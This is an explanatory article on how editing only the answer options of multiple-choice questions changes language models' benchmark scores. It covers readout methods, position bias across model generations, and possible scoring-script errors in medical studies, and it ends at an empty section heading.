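# What changing only the answer options of multiple-choice questions reveals about language models

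## Multiple-choice tests of language models and the ways to edit their options

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To find out what a model knows, researchers often give it multiple-choice questions like those in school and licensing exams. Each question comes with a short list of possible answers, and the model's score is its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Editing only the answer options can change that accuracy. Researchers use such edits to argue about what a score means, particularly whether the model knows the material or is responding to an incidental feature, such as the letter in front of an answer.

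The text of a multiple-choice question is called the stem. For example, the stem "Which planet has the greatest mass?" could have the options A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Earth and D. Saturn. Jupiter is the key, the option that counts as correct, and the other planets are distractors. Every option also has a label (here a letter) and a position in the list. In an ordinary test the second option is always labelled B, so if a model picks B too often, the results don't show whether it favours the letter or the position.

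How well a question tests knowledge depends largely on its distractors. ACVIM's *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025), which a college of veterinary specialists gives to its exam authors, call for questions that candidates with the required knowledge can answer correctly and others cannot. Mars is a weaker distractor than Saturn because anyone who knows that Mars is small will cross it out.

Multiple-choice tests became popular long before language models existed because they are easy to mark. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to a Kansas reading test of 1914 and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917. Marking by hand limited how widely the tests could be used until researchers working with IBM automated it. Language model researchers adopted the format for the same reason. Hendrycks, Burns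 and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, considered having models write free text, called that "notoriously difficult to evaluate", and built a multiple-choice test instead. A computer needs very little computation to check thousands of letter answers against an answer sheet. Balepur and colleagues found that 71% of the tasks in the report that accompanied GPT-4 were multiple-choice, although people rarely ask chatbots such questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes the format's persistence to the lack of a scalable alternative, and proposes using a second language model to check free answers against a reference.

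A test-taker who knows nothing still gets some questions right. With $n$ options, blind guessing has an expected accuracy of $1/n$, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. This is the chance level. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, include among their scoring methods one that takes an accuracy $a$ and a chance level $b$ and computes

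$$\frac{a-b}{1-b},$$

with negative results set to 0. On this scale, chance-normalised accuracy, guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its raw accuracy is $k + (1-k)/n$, and the rescaling gives back exactly $k$. (With $k = 0.6$ the raw score is 70% on four options and 64% on ten, for the same knowledge.) Real test-takers are messier than this, because half-knowledge often rules out some options and not others. And a score at chance does not mean that the model answers at random: one that always says A also gets 25% if a quarter of the keys stand at A.

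Six benchmarks, or fixed question sets that many researchers share, recur in this literature. MMLU, by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, with four options per question. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) drops the easy MMLU questions, adds harder ones from other sources and raises the number of options to as many as ten. ARC, from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), has 7,787 science questions taken from school exams, with three to five options each, divided into an Easy set and a Challenge set. GPQA has 448 four-option questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its Diamond subset as the hardest 198. MedQA, from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), contains questions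 from medical board exams in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses four-option questions as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

On WMDP, unlike the other tests, a low score is the reassuring result. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a high score does not by itself make a model dangerous. So anything in the options that lowers scores without reducing the model's knowledge would make the model seem safer than it is.

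### How an evaluator reads the answer

A person marks a box. A language model produces probabilities and text, and the evaluator has to decide what counts as its choice.

The quickest method is the first-token readout. The evaluator shows the model the stem and the labelled options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. The label with the highest probability is taken as the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU this way. The method needs only one pass through the model and always yields an answer, but it relies on the model to link each option to its label (symbol binding), and it requires access to the probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites the lack of access as the reason for switching to letters that the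 model writes out.

Reading generated text is closer to how people use these systems. The model writes a response, often with chain-of-thought (its reasoning, written out before the answer), and a program then searches the response for the model's choice. The score therefore depends partly on the search rule, especially when the model doesn't answer in the expected format. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues look for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, then try a second pattern, and pick an option at random if both fail. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares a strict rule, which gives zero to any response without a letter inside the prescribed tags, with a softer one that also accepts a bare letter or a phrase such as "the answer is B". *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second language model to find the choice, and that model can also report that the response contains no answer or several conflicting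 ones. When no choice can be found in a response to a four-option question, a random pick earns a quarter of a point on average, while the strict rule gives zero.

An evaluator can also do without labels and score the full text of each option. In the usual version, cloze scoring, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator computes how probable each answer text is as a continuation. If option $a_i$ consists of tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2, \ldots$ and $x$ is the question, its score is

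$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^1, \ldots, a_i^{j-1}).$$

Each additional token lowers this sum, so raw scores favour short options. One remedy is to divide the sum by the number of characters. Another is to subtract the log-probability of the option text without the question, because a common word like "Earth" is fairly likely to follow almost anything. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, prescribes the first remedy for MMLU and ARC's Easy set and the second for ARC's Challenge set. Cloze scoring also takes more computation. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, count one pass per option, or two with the second remedy, against a single pass for the first-token readout. Qian and colleagues also test a hybrid that lists the options without labels and then scores their full texts, so the model's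 input includes the alternatives.

These methods can give different answers for the same model on the same question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the planet question the model gives probability 0.90 to "The", 0.03 to A, 0.02 to B, and less to C and D. The first-token readout records A, Mars, but if the model is allowed to keep writing, it produces "The most massive planet is Jupiter, so the answer is B." Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, cite such openings, including a conversational "Sure", and refusals as reasons why the first token and the written answer differ. The failure is easy to miss because, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, comparing only the permitted options discards all the probability that lies elsewhere. The evaluator gets a normal-looking result even if the model would have written none of those options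 next. Chain-of-thought adds another source of disagreement, since the reasoning may lead to a different answer from the one the model would have given immediately.

Cloze scoring has a different flaw, because an option's score reflects both how likely its text is in general and how likely it is to be the right answer. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question about which quotation comes from *Macbeth*. The correct line may score lower than a wrong option because its English is unusual.

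The readout determines which edits can have an effect. In pure cloze scoring the prompt contains no list of options, so reordering or relabelling them cannot change the model's choice, and an added distractor matters only if it outscores every other option. "None of the other answers" would have nothing to refer to. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of MMLU alone, which suggests how easily two groups can run different tests under the same name. A finding about an option edit therefore applies to a model with a particular readout, and it may not hold for the same model with another.

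### Edits that keep the task and edits that alter it

Each row below changes the original planet question in one way. The relabelled version takes its unusual letters from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which used them in place of A to D.

| Version | Options | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Mars; B. Jupiter; C. Earth; D. Saturn | B. Jupiter |
| Reordered | A. Saturn; B. Earth; C. Jupiter; D. Mars | C. Jupiter |
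| Relabelled | Q. Mars; Z. Jupiter; R. Earth; X. Saturn | Z. Jupiter |
| Distractor added | A. Mars; B. Jupiter; C. Earth; D. Saturn; E. Uranus | B. Jupiter |
| Distractor rewritten | A. Neptune; B. Jupiter; C. Earth; D. Saturn | B. Jupiter |
| NOTA replacement | A. Mars; B. None of the other answers; C. Earth; D. Saturn | B. None of the other answers |

Reordering and relabelling keep the task. The same four planets are on offer, and a model that knows the answer should choose Jupiter under whatever letter and in whatever place it finds it. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, count both among changes that "should not" affect performance, while granting that reordering can move human results a little too. The inference is then fairly direct. If the model picks Jupiter in one order and Saturn in another, something other than the content of the options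 influenced the choice. (This assumes a readout that gives the same result twice on an identical prompt. If the evaluator draws the model's words at random from its probabilities, some answers will change with no edit at all, and that rate has to come off first.)

A model that changes its answer when the options are reordered doesn't necessarily lack the relevant knowledge. A slight bias toward the first option can change the answer of a model that only weakly favors Jupiter, but the same bias may have no effect on a question where the model strongly favors one answer. Giving the same answer in every order is also weak evidence of knowledge, since a model that always picks Saturn is consistent but wrong.

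Reordering can make some options nonsensical or false. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, and "both A and B" can become false when other options take over those letters. For some of their experiments, Alzahrani and colleagues went through three MMLU subjects by hand and reworded such questions before shuffling the options. Without that step, part of any drop in accuracy comes from questions that the shuffling made invalid.

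The remaining edits change the task, even when Jupiter is still the correct answer. Someone who knows only that the giant planets are more massive than the rocky ones can narrow the original options to Jupiter and Saturn, and a guess between them is right half the time. If Uranus is added, or Neptune replaces Mars, three candidates remain and the same person is right a third of the time. Some loss of accuracy is therefore legitimate, because the question is harder even though the person knows just as much as before and has no preference for any option letter.

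By adding answer options, researchers hope to learn how much of a score came from luck and shortcuts. Wang and colleagues argue for MMLU-Pro on these grounds, saying that three distractors leave too much room for both and so overstate what models can do. But added options can also simply make a question harder, and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds still more plausible options to MMLU-Pro for that purpose. A fall in accuracy alone could therefore mean that the original score relied on luck and shortcuts or that the questions became harder. Comparing chance-normalised scores removes the part of the fall explained by blind guessing, but not the part that comes from partial knowledge, as the planets example shows. Added options must also be wrong, which is hard to guarantee. MMLU-Pro's expert reviewers had to look for and remove supposed distractors that were correct.

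Rewriting a distractor leaves the number of options and the chance level unchanged, so blind guessing cannot explain a change in accuracy. The edit is meant to show whether the model recognised the key or merely rejected weak alternatives. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) raises the concern behind this test, that a model may choose whichever option seems least wrong while regarding others as partly right. In a question whose answer is Jupiter, if accuracy falls when Neptune replaces Mars, the old score depended on Mars being easy to dismiss. It is less clear whether this counts against the model, since telling Jupiter from Neptune takes finer knowledge than telling it from Mars. A careless rewrite can also spoil the item. Replacing Saturn with "the largest gas giant", for example, would create a second correct answer.

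NOTA replacement is the most drastic edit, because it replaces the correct option with "none of the above". The idea is that a model that works out the answer will notice that Jupiter is missing, while a model that matches a familiar question to a familiar answer will choose the closest remaining option, probably Saturn. But to get the point, a model must reject all three remaining planets firmly enough to choose an option that names none. Exam writers distrust such options even in tests for people, and Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) advises against using them. Someone who is certain that Jupiter is the heaviest planet can deduce the new answer, so a wrong choice is evidence that the test-taker lacks firm knowledge or the ability to apply it. Someone who would have picked Jupiter only as the best of the four options can't deduce the new answer this way, and loses a point they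 would have earned on the original question.

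## Reordering the options

Researchers reorder the options in three ways, and the same model can get three very different numbers from them.

### Three ways to reorder

In a single shuffle, the evaluator gives every question one new random order and compares the model's accuracy before and after.

In the answer-moving test, the evaluator runs the whole benchmark with every correct answer at A, then repeats this with every correct answer at B, at C and at D. This gives four accuracies, and the usual summary is their range, the highest minus the lowest.

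In a best-and-worst search, the evaluator tries different orders of each question's options and uses the answer key to pick one order that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong, if both exist. The gap is the model's accuracy on the favourable orders minus its accuracy on the unfavourable ones.

Suppose a model takes 100 four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. It knows 60 of the answers and gets those questions right however the options are ordered. On 20 others it always picks A, and on the last 20 it always picks D. Its accuracy is about 70% both before and after a single shuffle. In the answer-moving test, its accuracy is 80% when the correct answers are all at A or all at D, and 60% when they are all at B or all at C, a range of 20 points. In the search, the model can get all 40 questions it doesn't know right or all 40 wrong, depending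 on the orderings chosen, a gap of 40 points.

The single shuffle comes out at zero because gains and losses cancel. Let $a_k$ be the model's accuracy when the correct answer stands at position $k$, and $p_k$ the share of correct answers at that position in the original test. With $n$ options, the expected change from a random shuffle is roughly

$$\sum_k \left(\frac{1}{n} - p_k\right) a_k,$$

which is zero when the original test uses all positions equally. So even a strong preference for one letter barely moves the total on a balanced test. (The formula ignores the order of the distractors, and assumes that questions with the key at A are no harder than the others.)

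The search has the opposite problem, because it counts every question whose result at least one reordering can change. Across the 24 orders of four options, a model that picked at random each time would be right at least once with probability $1 - 0.75^{24}$, or 99.9%, and almost certainly wrong at least once too. Its gap would be close to 100 points even though it has no position bias. The gap is best read as a limit on how far someone who knows the answers could move the score by reordering the options.

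The answer-moving test is artificial too, because a model that always answers A scores 100% in one run and 0% in the other three. The evaluator also has to ask each question separately, because a model can learn the pattern when the correct answer keeps appearing in the same place, as Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) report in *The Order Effect*.

### Results on models from 2022 to 2024

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models and, for six of them, published MMLU scores with all the correct answers moved to the same position. They gave the models no worked examples (a zero-shot test) and took the first token as the answer. Meta's LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from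 60.9% with every correct answer at D to 74.2% with every correct answer at C.

These swings were large enough to change which of two models scored higher. GPT-3.5-turbo led LLaMA-30B by 14 points in the original order, but trailed it by 3 when every correct answer was at A. The best position also varied between models. Falcon-40B scored highest with the correct answers at C, while its instruction-tuned version scored highest with them at D, getting 69.1% there and 38.3% at A.

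Alzahrani and colleagues ran the same test on 11 models and found a still wider range. Llama-2-7B scored 66.4% with the correct answers at A and 23.4% with them at D, which is below the 25% chance level. Small models weren't always the worst. Yi-6B and phi-2 had ranges of about 6 points, while the much larger Llama-2-70B-chat went from 41.8% to 75.1%. For Llama-2-70B, tested zero-shot on MMLU in both studies, Zheng and colleagues found a range of 7 points and Alzahrani and colleagues found 13. Details such as the exact wording of the prompt probably affect the results, so a difference of a few points between two papers is weak evidence about the models.

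The largest effects in this literature come from searching for the option orders that give a model its lowest and highest accuracy. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reports gaps of about 13 to 75 points between these extremes for GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five question sets with three to five options per question. GPT-4's gap was smallest on logic puzzles, where it scored 92.3% in the original order, 84.2% in the worst orders and 97.3% in the best. Its gap was largest on abstract algebra, where its score ranged from 27% to 80%. InstructGPT's score on the logic puzzles ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%, with 64.0% in the original order. An ordinary shuffle would not lower a model's accuracy by 75 points, though people often quote "up to 75%" as if it would.

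Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order matters mainly when a model is uncertain among its top two or three options. To test this, they had each model rank the options, then fixed its top two in chosen positions and reordered the rest. When they chose positions to reduce the bias, usually next to each other, the gap for GPT-4 shrank to 15% of its original size on abstract algebra and 10% on the logic puzzles, so most of the gap came from the positions of the top two options.

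Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled MMLU twice and tested ten open models. Despite the title, their main measure is not accuracy on the shuffled test. It counts a question only if the model gets it right in the original order and again after the shuffle:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} V_0^i V_j^i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $M$ the number of shuffles. $V_0^i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in the original order and 0 if not, and $V_j^i$ is defined the same way for shuffle $j$. On this measure, Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3% and Falcon-40B-Instruct from 54.7% to 39.8%. All ten models' scores fell, but the measure can't exceed the original accuracy, so a drop was almost guaranteed.

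Lucky guesses explain most of its size. Take a model that knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest, with a fresh guess after each shuffle. If its original accuracy is $a$, then $(1-a)/3$ of the questions were lucky hits, and three quarters of those hits fail to repeat. The expected score is therefore

$$a - \frac{1-a}{4}.$$

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct this gives 75.4%, and Gupta and colleagues measured 75.3%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it gives 58.0%, which matches the measured value. The fit is worst for Falcon-40B-Instruct, with 43.4% expected and 39.8% measured. A model that picks A on every question it can't answer would lose as much on average as one that guesses, so the measure doesn't distinguish guessing from a preference for a letter. It does remove lucky hits, which was part of what Gupta and colleagues wanted.

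They also found the steepest declines in subjects that require problem solving, where Gemma-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 38.9% to 22.2%. They suggest that shuffling removes a useful aid, because over 95% of MMLU lists its options in a logical order, such as numbers from small to large. Researchers who study human exams recommend such an order to help weaker students. This explanation is plausible, but the formula already predicts 23.6% for Gemma in these subjects. Most of the extra decline comes from the model's low starting accuracy, which means that more of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

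Even modest changes in score can alter a leaderboard. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options in the three MMLU subjects they had checked by hand (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts), and five of the 11 models changed rank, though the top two did not. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and dropped from third to ninth, while Llama-2-13B-chat gained 6.0 points and rose from ninth to fifth.

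However, these three subjects have only about 300 questions in total. After the shuffle, the models in seventh, eighth and ninth place were within 1.6 points of each other, or about five questions. Yi-6B had one of the smallest ranges in the answer-moving test on all of MMLU, so its fall probably reflects the small sample more than the model. Alzahrani and colleagues' best-known result, that small edits can move a model by up to eight places, also covers new label symbols and a switch to cloze scoring, so it can't be attributed to reordering alone.

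### Model size, language and prompt in newer models

The most useful recent data come from *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran the answer-moving test on five Qwen3 models from Alibaba, two DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The smallest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. The English test used all 14,042 MMLU questions, with the correct answer placed in each of the four positions. The Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish tests used 25 translated questions per subject, or 1,425 per position.

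In English, Li and colleagues asked for either a direct answer or chain-of-thought, with either no examples or five worked examples (five-shot). In the other languages, they used only chain-of-thought without examples. Every model ran with its built-in reasoning mode off. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions.

| Model | English, direct | English, direct, 5 examples | English, chain-of-thought | English, chain-of-thought, 5 examples | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
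|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
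| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the correct answers moved from A to B, but only when it answered directly after five examples. Without the examples, its accuracy varied by 15.3 points, and with chain-of-thought by about 5.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less sensitive to order. The table supports this from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, but the trend is hard to see beyond that. Averaged over the four English prompts, the ranges for the seven larger models lie between 3.8 and 8.2 points, and Qwen3-32B has the lowest. With direct answers and no examples, Qwen3-235B has almost twice the range of Qwen3-8B. *Medmarks* (2026), a medical benchmark suite, also found that shuffling tends to hurt smaller models more,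 though its results varied a lot between question sets.

Language makes a bigger difference than size for some models. GPT-5.2 had a range of 3.6 points in English without examples, whether or not it used chain-of-thought. In Chinese its range was 20.8 points, the highest of all eight models. A range of two or three points could be noise on a sample this small, but 20.8 points is almost 300 of the 1,425 questions, far too many for chance. Across the four languages other than English, GPT-5.2 had the same average range as Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B was steady in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish but had a range of 29.5 points in Arabic. A model that is robust in English may therefore not be robust in another language, and the irregular pattern makes it hard to predict which languages will cause problems. DeepSeek-V4 was the exception, with a range of at most 3.4 points in any of the four.

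Worked examples can help or hurt. With direct answers in English, five examples increased the range for three of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, whose range rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points. One possible cause is that the model imitates the letters of the examples' answers, since five examples can't be spread evenly over four letters. Earlier results were also mixed. Zheng and colleagues saw LLaMA-30B switch from avoiding C to favouring it when they added five examples, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka still found large gaps with examples in the prompt.

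Alzahrani and colleagues tested the imitation idea by putting the correct answers to all five examples at the same letter. They report falls of 11 to 28 points for four models, but the comparison looks unfair because the scores with fixed letters come from three subjects, while the baselines look like averages over all of MMLU. For phi-2, the baseline is 56.8%, close to its 54.5% on all of MMLU without examples. On the three subjects they used for shuffling, phi-2 scored only 37.6% without examples, and with the fixed letters it scored between 36.7% and 41.7%. If these are the same three subjects, most of the reported fall disappears.

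Chain-of-thought prompting has a clearer effect. Without examples, it reduced the English range for six of Li and colleagues' eight models, often by more than half. The range stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and grew slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 also did worst of all with five chain-of-thought examples, where its range was 8.1 points, so no prompt suits every model.

Two other studies found less benefit from chain-of-thought, or none. Zheng and colleagues concluded that it did little to reduce GPT-3.5-turbo's bias. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 medical exam questions. A was the correct answer to 32.2% of them. The model chose A for 45.9% when it answered directly and 52.3% when it used chain-of-thought, which also lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%. Adding three worked examples to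 the direct-answer prompt had a larger effect, raising the share of A answers to 76%.

### Reasoning models and the newest releases

Beyond chain-of-thought prompting, developers train some models to write long reasoning before each answer, in a mode that users can often switch on or off. Li and colleagues call such models "nearly immune" to position bias, based on results from two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, with the reasoning mode on. DeepSeek-V4 had a range of only 1.5 points in English with ordinary chain-of-thought, which left little to improve, and its accuracy fell in reasoning mode. The visible improvement therefore comes from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. Li and colleagues give no reasoning-mode results for GPT-5.2, whose range of 20.8 points in Chinese would have made it a much harder test.

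A small range can also mean that the questions are too easy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a July 2026 study by Tamba, who tested four commercial models on every possible order of the options. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, the model was unsure of too few questions to reveal a preference. A model that answers nearly every MMLU question correctly will look immune on that benchmark, even if it always picks A when unsure. Testing the claim properly would require questions that reasoning models often get wrong.

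For now, reasoning models seem less sensitive to option order on average, but calling them "nearly immune" goes too far. *Medmarks* ran most of its multiple-choice sets once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled, and found that the scores of even leading models changed. On one small set, it also retested three leading models without changing the order, to measure how much their scores varied by chance. Reordering affected the score of Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, more than repetition did. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) also cites *More thinking, more bias*, a paper from the same year that links position bias in reasoning models to the length of their reasoning.

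There is very little evidence on models released in the second half of 2026. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a November paper on recognising places in images, mentions a "strong position bias" in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which did slightly better when the options were in the dataset's original order than when they were shuffled. The paper suggests that the model may have seen that order in training, or that the order may happen to suit its position bias. Recognising places is a different task from answering exam questions, so the result may not carry over. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, found order sensitivity with images more generally, across fourteen models that take both pictures and text. For ordinary text questions, the newest models tested by moving the correct answer are GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and Li and colleagues tested no model from Anthropic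 or Google.

### Conflicting results on medical questions

Results on medical exams range from almost no effect to a collapse. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options of six medical question sets. Sadanandan and Behzadan gave MedGemma-4B the same questions with the options randomly shuffled, with the options rotated by one or two places (those at the end return to the top), and with only the distractors swapped. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 200 questions from each of three sets, with one new order per question. Guan and colleagues tested the same model on 2,816 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions that the other three studies also used.

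| Study | Model | Original order | After a random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 47.8% |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B | 47.6% | 27.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 77.3% | 38.5% |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.64 |

(Guan and colleagues report F1 scores, which on tests like these are close to accuracy.)

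The results conflict partly because the studies use different measures. Sadanandan and Behzadan's main figure is the flip rate, the share of questions whose chosen option changes, which averages 59.1% over their four edits. Yang and colleagues report average accuracy, which can stay the same even if many answers change, because new errors can offset new correct answers. Their average for Qwen2.5-7B changed by 0.6 points, but its accuracy on one of the six sets changed by 2.0. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which rotated the options for commercial models on MMLU and ARC, also found that answers can become more stable without becoming more accurate.

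A general preference for some letter doesn't explain the two collapses in accuracy, because the formula for the single shuffle shows that it should hardly change the total when the correct answers are spread fairly evenly. For GPT-4o-mini to lose 39 points, its correct answers must have depended on the original order of each question's options. This could happen if the model had seen the tests in training and memorised the letters, so that it kept choosing B after the correct answer had moved to D. But when Guan and colleagues shuffled MedMCQA for the same model, they found a loss of about 2 points, whereas Xu and colleagues found one of 27. Guan and colleagues asked for a bare option number and Xu and colleagues for step-by-step reasoning, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

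An error in the scoring script could produce a similar collapse. After a shuffle, the script has to compare the model's answers with the new letters of the correct options. If it still uses the old letters after a rotation, it marks every correct answer wrong, because every correct option has moved, and a perfect model scores 0%. After a random shuffle, whichever option the model picks has a one in four chance of being at the old letter, so strong and weak models both score about 25%. If the evaluator swaps only the distractors, the correct option keeps its letter and the score is right.

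MedGemma's results resemble this pattern. If scored with the old letters, a model that gets 47.6% right and picks the same text in every order would score about 17% after a rotation, because roughly a third of its wrong choices would land on the old letter by chance. It would score 25% after a random shuffle and 47.6% after a swap of distractors. Sadanandan and Behzadan's table lists 20.2% and 21.9% for the two rotations, 27.3% for the shuffle and exactly 47.6% for the swap. (Their text gives a fall of 8.9 points for the swap, which contradicts the table.) In a separate experiment on 1,000 of the questions, they converted each answer back to the original options before scoring, and the model's accuracy did not collapse, averaging 45.1% per order.

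This doesn't prove that the script was wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the correct option moves from B to A, and the scoring correctly rejects the answer B. A model that had memorised the answer letters would also score below chance after a rotation. The case for a scoring error is weaker still for GPT-4o-mini, whose 38.5% is well above the 25% that scoring against the old letters would give on average. Checking the saved answers could settle the question for both models. In future studies, evaluators can catch such an error in advance by running the script on a simulated test-taker that always picks the correct text, which should still score 100% after a shuffle.

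## Separating how often answers change from where they land

An average accuracy can hide order sensitivity, just as the total after a single shuffle can. For example, a model can average 50% by getting half of the questions right in every order, or by getting every question right in half of the orders (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025, *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*).

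Counting how often a model chooses each letter can show which one it favours if the correct answers are spread evenly. Zheng and colleagues gave LLaMA-30B 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, and it chose A for 34.6% of them and D for 15.8%. Most tests spread their correct answers less evenly, and then the counts mislead. In *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Google's PaLM 2 chose A for 18.3% of a set of ARC questions. That is 6.7 points below an even 25%, but A was correct for only 22.6% of the questions, so the shortfall is really 4.3 points. An uneven spread can also hide a bias. If D is correct more often than the other letters, a model that prefers A may end up with balanced counts.

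Zheng and colleagues therefore measure recall instead. The recall for A is the share of questions with the key at A that the model gets right, and likewise for the other letters. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of these recalls:

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the recall for letter $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average recall. The number of keys at each letter no longer matters, but each recall still comes from a different group of questions, and one group may be harder than another. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, GPT-4.1 mini scored every option of 1,140 MMLU questions separately, so no option had a position, yet its RStd was 3.2 points. Forty-one of the questions had a key such as "all of the above", which makes little sense on its own, and 37 of those keys were at D. Without these 41 questions, accuracy at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%,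 close to the accuracy at the other letters.

### Rotating the options

Rotation solves this problem by showing every question several times, so that each option appears once at every position. The planet question needs four versions.

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mars | Jupiter | Earth | Saturn |
| Rotated once | Saturn | Mars | Jupiter | Earth |
| Rotated twice | Earth | Saturn | Mars | Jupiter |
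| Rotated three times | Jupiter | Earth | Saturn | Mars |

As the options move, a model that knows the answer picks B, C, D and A in turn, using each position once, while a model that always picks A chooses four different planets.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of questions for which the model doesn't choose the same option in every rotation. Only the option's text counts, so the model that always says A flips on the planet question even though its letter never changes. One of the paper's real examples asks which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only when heat was at A. In the other three, it gave heat 32% to 44% of the probability and the option at A 56% to 68%.

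The flip rate measures only how often answers change. To measure where they land, Ok and colleagues take all the answers to the flipping questions and calculate the share at each position. The standard deviation of these shares is the positional skew. It is zero if the answers are spread evenly, and it grows as they concentrate on particular positions. The same calculation on the answers to all questions, including the stable ones, gives the pooled standard deviation. All three measures can be calculated without an answer key.

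### Two factors behind uneven letter shares

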